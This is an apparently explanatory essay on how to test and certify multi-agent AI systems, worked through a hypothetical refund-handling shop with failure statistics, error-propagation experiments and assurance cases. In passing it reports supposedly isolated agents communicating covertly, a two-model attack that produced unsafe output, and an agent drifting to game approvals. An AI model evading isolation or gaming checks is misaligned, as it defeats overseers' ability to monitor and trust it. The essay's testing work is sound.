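| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task's instructions, repeating steps, not noticing that the task is finished |
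| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting away from the task, not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result |

The groups don't separate failures between agents from failures within one agent, so they don't show that about a third of failures arose between agents. A single agent can also drift away from its task (7.4% of failures) or fail to ask for clarification (6.8%). The types that clearly need two agents are much rarer: withholding information from another agent accounts for 0.8% of failures, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. Some failures in the "system design" group may also have begun with a bad message from another agent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same shares for a different system, so it probably reprints these figures and shouldn't count as independent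 confirmation.

Kim and colleagues used a separate category for coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicts over who does what. The rate of these failures was 1.8% for centralized teams, 3.2% for decentralized ones and 12.4% for hybrid ones. Numerical errors, which a single agent can make on its own, were more common in all three, at 18% to 26%. Having an orchestrator also prevented some errors. Centralized teams overlooked something already established at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents.

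These studies suggest that many failures in teams are of kinds that tests of single agents could reveal. They can't give an exact share, partly because it is hard to tell why a run failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models acting as judges may blame different causes for the same failure. Testers can get better evidence by running the suspect agent alone several times on the exact input it received during the failed run. If it often makes the same mistake, a test of that agent could have caught the problem, provided someone had thought to try that input.

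Some failures occur only when agents work in a group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

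### Following one wrong message

To find out how errors spread through a team, testers can plant one and follow it:

1. Assemble the agents as the organization intends to use them, with the same models, instructions, tools, permissions and memory.
2. Run many ordinary tasks and save every message. If the real system will keep its memory between tasks, do the same in the test.
3. Replace or change one agent, leave the others alone, and run the same tasks again.
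4. Restore the original agent. Then change one message between two agents, and run each task both with and without the change.
5. Record which agents receive the error, repeat it, act on it or correct it, and whether the final result is wrong.
6. Repeat this with other messages, and then with an error in an input that all the agents share.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same tasks, faults and success criteria for every system it compares, so that none gets an easier test. Because agents' answers vary between runs, testers also need many pairs of runs to separate the effect of the message from chance.

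Step 5 has to record the error's path as well as the final result, because an error can travel far without doing harm. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that an agent may see the evidence against a planted falsehood only if it happens to use the right tool. If the falsehood survives, testers need to know whether the agent ignored the evidence or never saw it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They dropped, delayed or altered messages, or removed some of their content, in teams of agents working on web, software and office tasks. In the sequential layout, a planner sends instructions to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a final agent, which makes the decision. The flat layout also lets the worker send messages directly to the final agent.

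The effect of losing a message depended on which message it was. The table shows how often one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, still completed tasks on an administrative website, counting only tasks that it completed when no message was lost:

| Lost message | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an action | 91% | 87% |
| Result returned from the website | 72% | 76% |
| Evidence sent to the verifier | 0% | 94% |

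After losing a result from the website, the worker could often look again. In 82 of the 110 such runs without the extra route, it got another table of data from the website, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which it got no other table all failed. The worker had finished using its tools by the time it sent its evidence to the verifier, so the task could recover from a loss at that step only through the flat layout's other route.

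Across all the faults, flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time and sequential teams 3.3%. This gap partly reflects the design of the test, since the direct route always carried an undamaged copy of the evidence. A fault that affected both routes would have removed the advantage. The grading also exaggerates some failures, because a run could fail for missing evidence even when its answer was right. Still, in matched runs, switching to the flat layout turned 19% to 27% of failures into successes, while switching to another model did so for less than 5%. Testing each model alone would not have shown how much the extra route mattered.

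Testers can't rely on error messages to find these faults. About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate warning. When Zhou and colleagues removed part of a message but left it readable, 76% of the resulting failures were silent, and the next agent carried on with less information.

### Calculating how far an error spreads

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave an error either to all the agents, through their shared input, or to only one agent. They tested six layouts and three open models on questions that required facts from several documents. The shared error lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and the error given to one agent by only about 2 to 4. For the shop, a false note in the common memory could therefore be much more dangerous than the same falsehood in one message.

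A team's normal accuracy predicted its robustness poorly. With one of the models, two layouts answered 38% and 34% of questions correctly before the researchers added a shared error. Afterwards, the first layout's accuracy fell to 8% and the second's only to 28%.

The researchers then used measurements of how each agent responded to errors to try to predict how much an error would change the final answer. In a simplified version of their method, each agent multiplies an error's size by some factor. Suppose the shop's letter-writing agent passes on 0.8 of an error and its deciding agent passes on 0.5. The direct route between them carries 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the original error. If another route runs through the agent that looks up past claims, which passes on 0.25, that route carries 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1. Adding the two routes gives a total effect of 0.5. This resembles Cheung's sum over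 all the routes through a program. The real method tracks several kinds of error at once and treats each round of a feedback loop as a separate step.

These predictions put different conditions in nearly the right order of severity, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85. The best simpler method, which predicted the final error directly from the original one, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.58. The new method was barely better at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. As with Kim and colleagues' model, the order was much easier to predict than the size.

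In another test, the researchers disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent. Their method chose correctly 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was correct only 43% of the time, because a working agent can also produce very different output when it receives bad input.

This is good evidence that measurements of separate agents can help explain a team with loops. But Yu and colleagues took them while the agents were working together, so each agent received realistic messages. Testing an agent alone on invented messages might give different factors. A new layout could also change what the agents send one another, which would require measuring the agents again.

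### Why nobody can test every combination

Zhou and colleagues needed 18,900 runs for their main experiment: 100 tasks, three models, three layouts, seven conditions (six faults and one normal run) and three repetitions. All the agents in a team used the same model. If each of the four agents in one layout could use any of the three models, there would be 3⁴ = 81 combinations instead of 3, and that layout alone would need 170,100 runs, still with only one fault at a time.

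Adding agents also increases the number of possible connections. Five agents have 20 possible one-way connections between them, and each may be present or absent, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible layouts. If agents can create other agents while they run, even the number of agents isn't fixed.

Changing one agent at a time keeps the work manageable, but the result may depend on the rest of the team. Kim and colleagues tested a weaker orchestrator in centralized teams doing web research. With Anthropic's models, replacing the strong orchestrator with a weak one while keeping strong workers raised the score from 0.32 to 0.42. The same kind of change lowered scores with OpenAI's and Google's models. The tests used one benchmark and models that developers have since replaced, but they show that a stronger agent doesn't always improve the team. Adding a checking agent can also do harm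 if it introduces more errors than it fixes.

A designer can reduce the number of combinations by preventing some agents from exchanging messages or sharing memory. Testers then have to check that those agents are actually isolated. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with one another.

Sometimes an organization can't assemble the whole system because it doesn't own all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes teams of agents under one organization's control from agents that meet on a shared platform or the open internet. In the last two cases, interactions can cause failures that no single organization has the power to prevent. If customers begin sending their own agents to claim refunds, the shop can test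 its side against a few example agents, but the customers can switch to different ones the next day.

### What tests of each agent are still good for

A consensus report on AI safety research from an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 says interactions between agents can cause failures even when no individual agent is at fault. It advises organizations to test for these failures even if every agent has passed its own safety evaluation. It also counts this among the newest areas of agent governance, with much still to work out. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) likewise argues that checking each component can't replace checking the system.

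Tests of single agents are still worthwhile under both positions. Reid and colleagues call single agents the building blocks of the systems they study, and think any organization using several agents must already account for single agents' failures. Richard and colleagues doubt that current evidence can support broad claims about a whole system, but think narrower claims are possible. Experiments by Yu and colleagues support this more moderate view, because they were able to identify which errors were likely to matter most by measuring each agent.

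Suppose the shop replaces only the agent that looks up past claims. It can first test the new agent alone, using requests that the other two agents sent to the old one, and reject it if it does badly. If the new agent passes, the shop still has to run all three together, but it can start by checking the messages the new agent sends and the kinds of error it passed on most often when tested alone.

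## How many runs of the whole system are needed

Suppose the shop runs its three refund agents together on 100 simulated claims and never sees a wrong payment. Agents that make a wrong payment on 1 claim in 100 would still pass this test 37% of the time. The number of clean runs the shop needs depends on how rare it wants wrong payments to be and how many of its runs count as separate trials.

### The rule of three

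If each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only risks above about 3%.

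To show that at most one claim in 1,000 goes wrong, the shop needs 3,000 clean runs. At five minutes each, that is about ten days of computing. To show that at most one in a million goes wrong, it would need 3 million clean runs, which would take more than 28 years on one computer.

If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need 4,700 runs to support the same claim of one in 1,000. It has to decide in advance how many failures it will accept, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

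The rule also assumes that the simulated claims resemble real ones and that testers notice every failure. If they miss one wrong payment in five, 3,000 clean runs support a limit of 1.25 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some critical aircraft systems are allowed at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of running one copy. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), and each aircraft has many critical systems.

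At NASA, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered several ways around this problem:

- **Testing many copies.** For a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure even with 10,000 copies running.
- **Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement.** They fitted a trend to one program's record and found that 23 bugs would have to go before it met the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.
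- **Testing faster than real time.** This can work for a system that receives one input a day, because testers could get through a day's use in a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second.
- **Using redundant programs.** Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about once in several billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely never show it.

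The last case matters most for testing by parts. Engineers could measure each version correctly, multiply the results, and still be wrong by a factor of several hundred, and no feasible test of the whole system would reveal the error.

Fixing a bug improves a program's reliability less as testing goes on, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. At the 130th, the expected time to the next failure had more than tripled, but the total testing time was 70 times that new figure.

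Cheaper computing has helped since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that engineers can now simulate very long tests. More of the doubt then concerns the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. The limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can afford, and Littlewood and Strigini reject the common belief that they had set a fixed number for it.

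Road deaths are also too rare for test driving to show before release that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. The US rate used in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they are no worse, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, the same 100 cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have a good chance of showing it.

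Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. But the cars drove those miles in service, after the company had decided they were safe enough to release. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. It gave no separate comparison for fatal crashes on data up to March 2026, because it did not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

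Running the whole system therefore can't replace evidence about its parts when failures must be extremely rare. Designers can also avoid needing such a low failure rate from any one system. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote their first paper, no one could assume under British nuclear guidelines that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure with 30,000 trials without a failure, and the plant needs separate protection to reach the lower rate it requires.

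### What counts as a separate trial

Feedback makes it easy to overestimate how much testing a team has done. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 claims of 100 steps each and finds no mistakes. A tester who counts each step as a separate trial would have 10,000 trials and would conclude that at most 3/10,000, or 0.03%, of steps go wrong.

Suppose that in 2% of runs the agent opens the wrong customer's account at the start, which makes every later step wrong too. Across many runs, 2% of all steps are wrong, which is 67 times the tester's limit. But there is a 13% chance that 100 runs include none of these bad runs. Because all the steps in a run go right or wrong together, the 10,000 steps count as only 100 independent trials, and the correct limit is 3%.

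Most cases lie between these extremes. If n steps come from runs of m steps each, and any two steps in the same run have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

```
effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
```

This is the number of independent steps that would estimate the average error rate equally precisely. For the shop's 10,000 steps:

| Correlation within a run | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper limit on the error rate |
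|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

A test without failures gives no information about ρ, because it has no failures that could have clustered. Counting runs is safer unless other evidence shows that the correlation is low.

Whole runs can also depend on one another. If the shop does its 100 runs in five batches of 20, and the runs in each batch share a memory, one false note could spoil an entire batch. In the worst case, the 100 runs count as only five trials. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives a limit of 45%. Erasing the memory and restoring the simulated shop before each run can make the runs independent, provided the agents have no other way to communicate. METR found that some supposedly isolated agents did have another way.

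Repeating the same tasks has a similar effect. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each to measure consistency, a sensible use of repetition. But suppose an agent had passed all 130 runs. Treating every run as a separate trial would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2%. If success depended entirely on the task, the runs would count as only 26 trials, and the limit would be about 11%. A team that wants to know the failure rate across all its work will usually learn more from a new task than from a repeat.

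An agent's failure rate may also change as its history or memory grows. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must then estimate the rate separately for each point in time, which takes even more tests. A hundred failure-free runs of 100 steps provide no direct evidence about step 500. Richard and colleagues note that an agent with persistent memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change.

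When a developer replaces the model, the count of runs starts again. If the shop can manage 1,000 runs a month and its supplier updates the model monthly, its own runs alone cannot show a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000 for any one version. Bug fixes cause the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a fix can introduce a new and possibly worse fault, and that running the system for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't.

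Waymo combines crashes and miles from all its software versions, because dividing them by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. The combined data measure how its service has affected road safety so far, but not how safe the newest version is. Waymo uses a separate approval process for that.

### Searching for failures

Testers can find failures much faster by trying to cause them than by running ordinary claims. They might write deceptive letters, block payment confirmations, or have a language model invent difficult customers. A single overpayment shows that the system can overpay, and the shop can start fixing the cause without knowing how often overpayments happen.

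Finding a failure is different from estimating its frequency. If the agent overpays on 10 of 200 deceptive letters, that does not mean it overpays on 5% of real claims, because few customers write such letters. Littlewood and Strigini therefore see stress tests of software mainly as an aid to debugging. If a search finds no failures, the tester still can't use 3/n as an upper limit on the failure rate, because the inputs were chosen instead of sampled from normal use.

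To estimate a frequency from difficult cases, the shop needs to know how often they occur. If 1% of real claims are deceptive, then

```
overall rate = 0.01 × rate on deceptive claims + 0.99 × rate on ordinary claims
```

Suppose testers try 500 claims of each type, and the agent overpays on 50 of the deceptive claims and none of the ordinary ones. If about 1% of all claims are deceptive, overpayments on deceptive claims make up about 0.1% of all claims. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about ten deceptive claims and one overpayment, so the deliberate search estimates the rate of overpayments on deceptive claims much better.

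Even after 500 clean runs, the failure rate on ordinary claims could be as high as 0.6%, which would matter six times as much as all the deceptive claims. This method therefore saves runs only if the shop has another reason to believe that ordinary claims almost never fail. It also depends on the 1% figure. If the shop found overpayments on claims that nobody considered difficult, it would know that the first assumption was wrong, and it could check the 1% figure against a sample of real letters.

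### Splitting a rare failure into stages

A serious failure may require several unlikely events in a row. Suppose the shop refunds a customer twice only if a confirmation gets lost, the agent then repeats the order, and the payment service fails to recognize the duplicate. If the probabilities of these events are 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 200, each given that the earlier events have happened, the probability of a double refund is one in a million. Testers would need about a million ordinary runs, on average, to see one.

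They can instead save the state of the system whenever it gets closer to failure:

1. Run 10,000 ordinary claims and save every case in which a confirmation gets lost, which should give about 100 cases.
2. Restart from these cases 5,000 times in total, and save about 100 in which the agent repeats the order.
3. Restart from those cases 20,000 times in total, and count the duplicates that get through, which should again be about 100.
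4. Multiply the three proportions.

This takes 35,000 runs, most of them partial. With about 100 events at each stage, the final estimate typically has an error of about 17%, or more if restarts from the same saved case tend to end the same way. Unlike an estimate made by multiplying the results of separate part tests, this one uses the situations that the assembled system reached.

The method, called splitting, assumes that every double refund passes through the chosen stages. But a customer might also get two refunds by claiming under two order numbers, and the calculation would leave out those cases. An ordinary run in which a double refund skipped a stage would reveal the mistake, but such runs may be too rare to observe.

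Testers must also be able to save everything that affects what happens next, including the agent's conversation, its memory, the payment records and the state of the simulated customer. Some randomness must remain after a restart, because a deterministic system would do the same thing every time. To check for these problems, testers can repeat the procedure with fresh runs and see whether the estimates agree. They can also use the procedure on a more common failure and compare the estimate with a direct count.

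### Starting from evidence about the parts

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they run it. The mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* quotes a researcher who co-wrote a reply to Kalra and Paddock. He argues that nobody would develop a car without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

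Bayesian methods make this calculation explicit. They begin with a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate is on the earlier evidence, and then update it with the test results. In one simple version of the prior that Littlewood and Strigini use, the earlier evidence counts as b clean runs. After n more clean runs, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below

```
3/(b + n)
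```

With b = 0, this is the rule of three. If evidence about the parts justifies a credit of 2,000 runs, the shop needs only 1,000 real runs to support a limit of one in 1,000.

The credit is hard to justify. Tests of the parts may support an upper limit on the system's failure rate, such as the sum of the parts' failure rates, but only if the parts receive inputs similar to those in the tests once they are connected. Littlewood and Strigini warn that calculations from parts usually assume the design is correct and so leave out mistakes such as missing requirements. A developer's past success also supports only a modest credit. If a method worked on all ten earlier projects, and we had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it will work on the next is 11/12, or about 92%.

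When the test is short, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. In one example, an engineer runs a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach this conclusion, the engineer must have believed before the test that the chance was 46%.

An early failure can show that a prior was too generous. If the shop's prior gives it credit for 2,000 runs, the chance of any failure in its first 100 real runs should be only about 5%. A clean record is weaker evidence that the prior was not too generous, because a system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without failing.

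Even if we ignore the earlier evidence, we still have to choose a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results. After 3,000 runs without a failure, one common choice gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 3,000, and another gives 1 in 6,000. The paper recommends using all the available information and being "candid" instead of deliberately cautious.

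Sometimes the evidence about a part suggests that a certain failure is impossible. For example, the shop's payment service rejects any refund larger than the price paid. After examining the service and every route to it, engineers might be 95% sure that the agent can't overpay anyone. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is about how to draw cautious conclusions from such partial confidence.

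Before any tests, the chance of overpaying on the first claim could be as high as 5%, because the system might overpay on every claim if the engineers are wrong. 1,000 clean runs would rule out such an obvious fault. They would not rule out a fault that appears once in a million runs, but such a fault is unlikely to affect the next claim. The worst case is a fault that appears about once in 1,000 runs, and even then the chance of overpaying on the next claim is only about 1 in 50,000. Without the examination, a simple Bayesian estimate from the same runs would be 1 in 1,000.

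This result depends heavily on the engineers' 95% confidence. If they should have been only 50% sure, the worst-case chance would be about 1 in 3,600. One overpayment would prove that they had missed something, but runs without one can't confirm that 95% was the right figure.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a suitable design can reduce such calculations to simple arithmetic. At the shop, an overpayment can happen only if the agent places an excessive order and the payment service's limit has a fault. If the agent places an excessive order on 1 claim in 500, and there is a 5% chance that the limit contains any fault, the chance of an overpayment is at most 1/500 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000. Because a limit with no faults never fails, the engineers don't have to show that the two parts fail on different claims, which was the obstacle for redundant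 programs. They do need separate grounds for the two figures, since one misunderstanding of the refund rules could make both too low. They also have to measure the agent's figure in runs with the payment service connected, because the agent may change its next order after a rejection.

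## Deciding what the evidence supports and when it expires

Suppose the shop has 3,000 clean runs of its refund agent. It still has to decide whether to let the agent pay real customers, and for how long. To decide, it needs an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects the two.

The claim might be that the agent will make a wrong payment on at most 1 in 1,000 claims over the next three months. The evidence is the 3,000 runs. The argument is the explanation of why those runs are a good guide to the next three months. For example, the simulated customers must write like real ones, and the tested agent must have the same model, instructions and memory as the one that goes live.

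For agents, Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of the case. If it is missing or unsound, the case looks complete even though nobody has examined whether the test results apply to the system in use. They note that testers collect evidence from a particular version, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures. The evidence supports a claim only as far as all of these match the system in use.

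A test of the shop's policy check alone could fail to match in every respect:

- **Version:** the tested copy may contain last month's refund rules.
- **Conditions:** the test submits each claim once, but the agent may resubmit it.
- **Sampled points:** customers wrote the test claims, but in use the agent rewords them.
- **Measure:** the test counts wrong decisions on single descriptions, but the shop cares how many bad claims end in a refund.

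Every test result for the parts can therefore be correct while the claim about the whole system is false. Richard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) attacked two AI models. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who used both together got unsafe output 43% of the time. The attacker was looking for a harmful combination, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary combinations fail.

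### What established tests assume

Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They found that these practices rely on eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups. The last column gives examples of how the refund agent could break each one.

| Group | Assumption | How the refund agent could break it |
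|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide the relevant behavior into classes and sample each class | It settles a claim in a way that nobody listed, such as promising a discount |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which old emails to read |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and services is fixed | Someone connects it to a courier's tracking service |
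| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | A note about one claim affects the next |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its notes alter its decisions without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | It starts to favor closing claims quickly over deciding them correctly |
| Composability | A part behaves in the system as it did alone, and testers can work out how the whole behaves from its parts and their specified interactions | The policy check receives claims that the agent has reworded |
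| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | A clerk has two seconds to approve each payment |

The paper concludes that agents weaken all eight assumptions. This is an inference from the properties of agents and descriptions of testing methods, not from experiments, and the paper acknowledges that classified programs may already use better methods. The experiments with lost messages and planted errors provide more direct evidence about composability.

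Testing the whole system doesn't guarantee reliable evidence. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported improvement was smaller than the normal variation between runs, so it could have been due to chance.

### Claims that may still be possible

In their view, the public record can't support a broad claim such as "these agents handle refunds safely". They think narrower claims are possible if the methods for testing them mature:

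- The agent is trustworthy in a stated role and range of situations, such as refunds under 200 euros on orders from the past year.
- Testers can recognize a bad run even when its result looks right, for example if the agent pays the correct amount after reading another customer's records.
- A program checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
- Testers know how much runs normally vary, so they can tell when behavior has really changed.

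Makers of self-driving cars already make claims of the first kind by stating the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Such claims are harder to make when an opponent, such as a dishonest customer, is trying to create situations outside the stated range.

The second claim requires a reliable way to judge whole runs. Teams often use language models for this, but Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no model judged well on every type of task. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. The shop should therefore have people grade a sample of runs and compare their verdicts with the model's.

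### What researchers have studied

Mirto and colleagues sorted their 262 papers by main subject. They put 105 under behavior, 61 under safety, 47 under systems of several agents, 35 under regulation, and only 14 under whether evidence stays valid over time. A second reviewer, working independently, put 10 in the last group.

These figures count papers, so they don't measure how often agents fail because of outdated evidence. The survey also did not assess the quality of the studies. Mirto and colleagues found no assurance cases in the papers on behavior or on several agents, partly because they classified a paper as regulatory if its main product was an assurance argument, whatever the argument was about.

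They describe five mismatches between simple tests of parts and what agents require:

- **Determinacy:** the same test can produce different runs.
- **Decomposition:** many failures arise between the planner, memory, tools, users and other agents.
- **Specification:** goals such as "use tools safely" don't translate into exact requirements.
- **Environment:** services, data and people change and respond, unlike a fixed test setup.
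- **Time:** a system that was acceptable at release can change through memory, updates and new ways of working.

Mirto and colleagues grant that several of these problems are old, since engineers have long tested control systems whose surroundings respond, and programmers of distributed systems have long dealt with results that vary between runs. They say three properties are new or worse in agents: nobody can list all the acceptable runs, plain language serves as an interface whose meaning can change without notice, and memory can alter behavior within a single deployment. The second is partly a matter of degree, since the meaning of the aircraft signal "flaps extended" could also change while the interface document stayed the same.

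Much of classical testing still applies. Engineers can test tools and interfaces, analyze the hazards of particular tool calls and handoffs, inject faults into tools' replies and agents' messages, and control which versions of models and tools are in use. According to Mirto and colleagues, none of these methods alone can turn assurances about parts into a claim about whole runs.

### What evidence each kind of system needs

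The right mix of evidence depends on whether the system has a loop and how much engineers can prove about it:

| System | From the parts | From whole runs | From monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | Failure rates on the inputs each part will receive, and a check that the parts' requirements add up to what people want | A test of the connected parts on recorded inputs, including unusual combinations | Whether the mix of inputs or the error rate has changed |
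| A loop with proven bounds | Proof of the bound, and evidence that the real parts meet its assumptions | Enough closed-loop tests to check that the proof describes the system as built | Whether delays, limits and other assumptions still hold |
| A loop without proven bounds | Tests that find faults and help locate them | The main evidence: enough independent runs, as long as those in use, with faults and difficult users | Results of a random sample of real runs, starting with a small release |
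| A loop whose parts change through memory or updates | The same tests, repeated on each changed part | The same runs, repeated for each version and with realistic accumulated memory | Changes in behavior as well as in software, with a date on which the evidence expires |

A system can belong in different rows for different claims. An engineer may be able to prove that a heating system never sets a temperature above 22 degrees, but still need whole runs to find out whether it keeps people comfortable.

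The period a claim covers matters too. Customers create a feedback loop around the original refund system over a year, so the first row can support a claim about next month but not one about next year.

### Evidence for the two refund systems

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the shop wants to show that its original system, without the agent, gives a wrong result on at most 5% of claims. A clerk has worked out the right answers to 2,000 recent claims, and the shop tests the payment service on 3,000 separate orders.

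| Test | Wrong results | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim reader alone | 60 of 2,000 | 3.7% |
| Policy check alone, using the clerk's readings | 20 of 2,000 | 1.5% |
| Payment service alone, given correct decisions | 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Whole system | 80 of 2,000 | 4.8% |

Adding the limits for the three parts gives 5.3%, which is too high to support the claim. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so there is up to a 15% chance that at least one of them is. The test of the whole system supports the claim directly. The part tests are still useful because they show that the claim reader causes most errors.

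After release, the clerk checks 300 randomly chosen claims a month. If 4% are still wrong, the clerk will find about 12 errors. The shop retests if there are 20 or more, which at that rate would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate doubled to 8%, each monthly check would have a more than 80% chance of catching it. The shop also retests if it replaces the claim reader's model, changes its refund rules or starts selling a new kind of product. Even without these changes, it lets the evidence expire after three months, because customers may learn which explanations win refunds.

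For the agent, the shop makes separate claims that need different evidence and expire for different reasons:

| Claim | Evidence | What triggers retesting |
|---|---|---|
| No customer gets back more than the price paid | Engineers examined the payment service and every route to it, and 200 attempts to exceed the limit failed | Any change to the service, its records or those routes, or a single overpayment |
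| At most 1% of valid claims end without the right refund, if the agent starts each claim without notes | One failure in 500 independent runs with simulated customers, which gives an upper limit of about 0.9% | A new model, instruction, tool or limit on attempts, or seven failures in a monthly sample of 300 valid claims |
| The same is true after three months of notes | Runs starting from ten separately accumulated memories, with no failures | The events above, a change in how the agent keeps notes, or the end of the three months |

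If the shop replaces the agent's model, the second and third claims expire, but the first still holds because it doesn't depend on what the agent does. The third claim has the weakest evidence because, in the worst case, the ten memories count as only ten trials, and up to 26% of such memories could still be bad. If the shop erased the notes after each claim, it would no longer need the third claim.

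Its monthly sample has to include refused and abandoned claims, since counting complaints would miss customers who gave up. Someone also needs to look at the parts together, because monitoring each layer of an AI system separately can hide related problems, as Xing and Lin (2025) argue in *Looking Forward*. For example, the agent might resubmit slightly more claims while the policy check approves slightly more of them. Each change might look normal alone, but together they could mean the agent has found wording that gets bad claims approved.

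### When evidence goes out of date

Evidence can expire even if nobody installs anything. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that combines reports from a group of ships and passes the resulting picture from one watch to the next. It also passes on its own inferences unlabeled, so the next officer can't tell them from observations. The inferences affect the system's later behavior, but its software version stays the same and nothing prompts a new test.

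Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs results from the exact configuration in use. They advise recording every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow, and retesting any affected parts. In a loop, a change to one part can affect all the others, so the team also has to run the whole loop again.

The test equipment has versions too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each test verdict to the versions of the work and the checker, and to the environment of the run. If the shop makes its simulated customers more persistent and the agent's score falls, the agent may not have become worse. The shop can check by running the old agent with the new simulated customers.

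Mirto and colleagues want teams to decide which changes will invalidate a claim, which warning signs are serious enough to act on, and how much to retest. Otherwise, monitoring may detect a change without helping anyone decide whether the system can stay in use. They say methods for making these decisions about agents are still missing. A review they cite covered 49 healthcare agents and found almost no monitoring for such changes after release.

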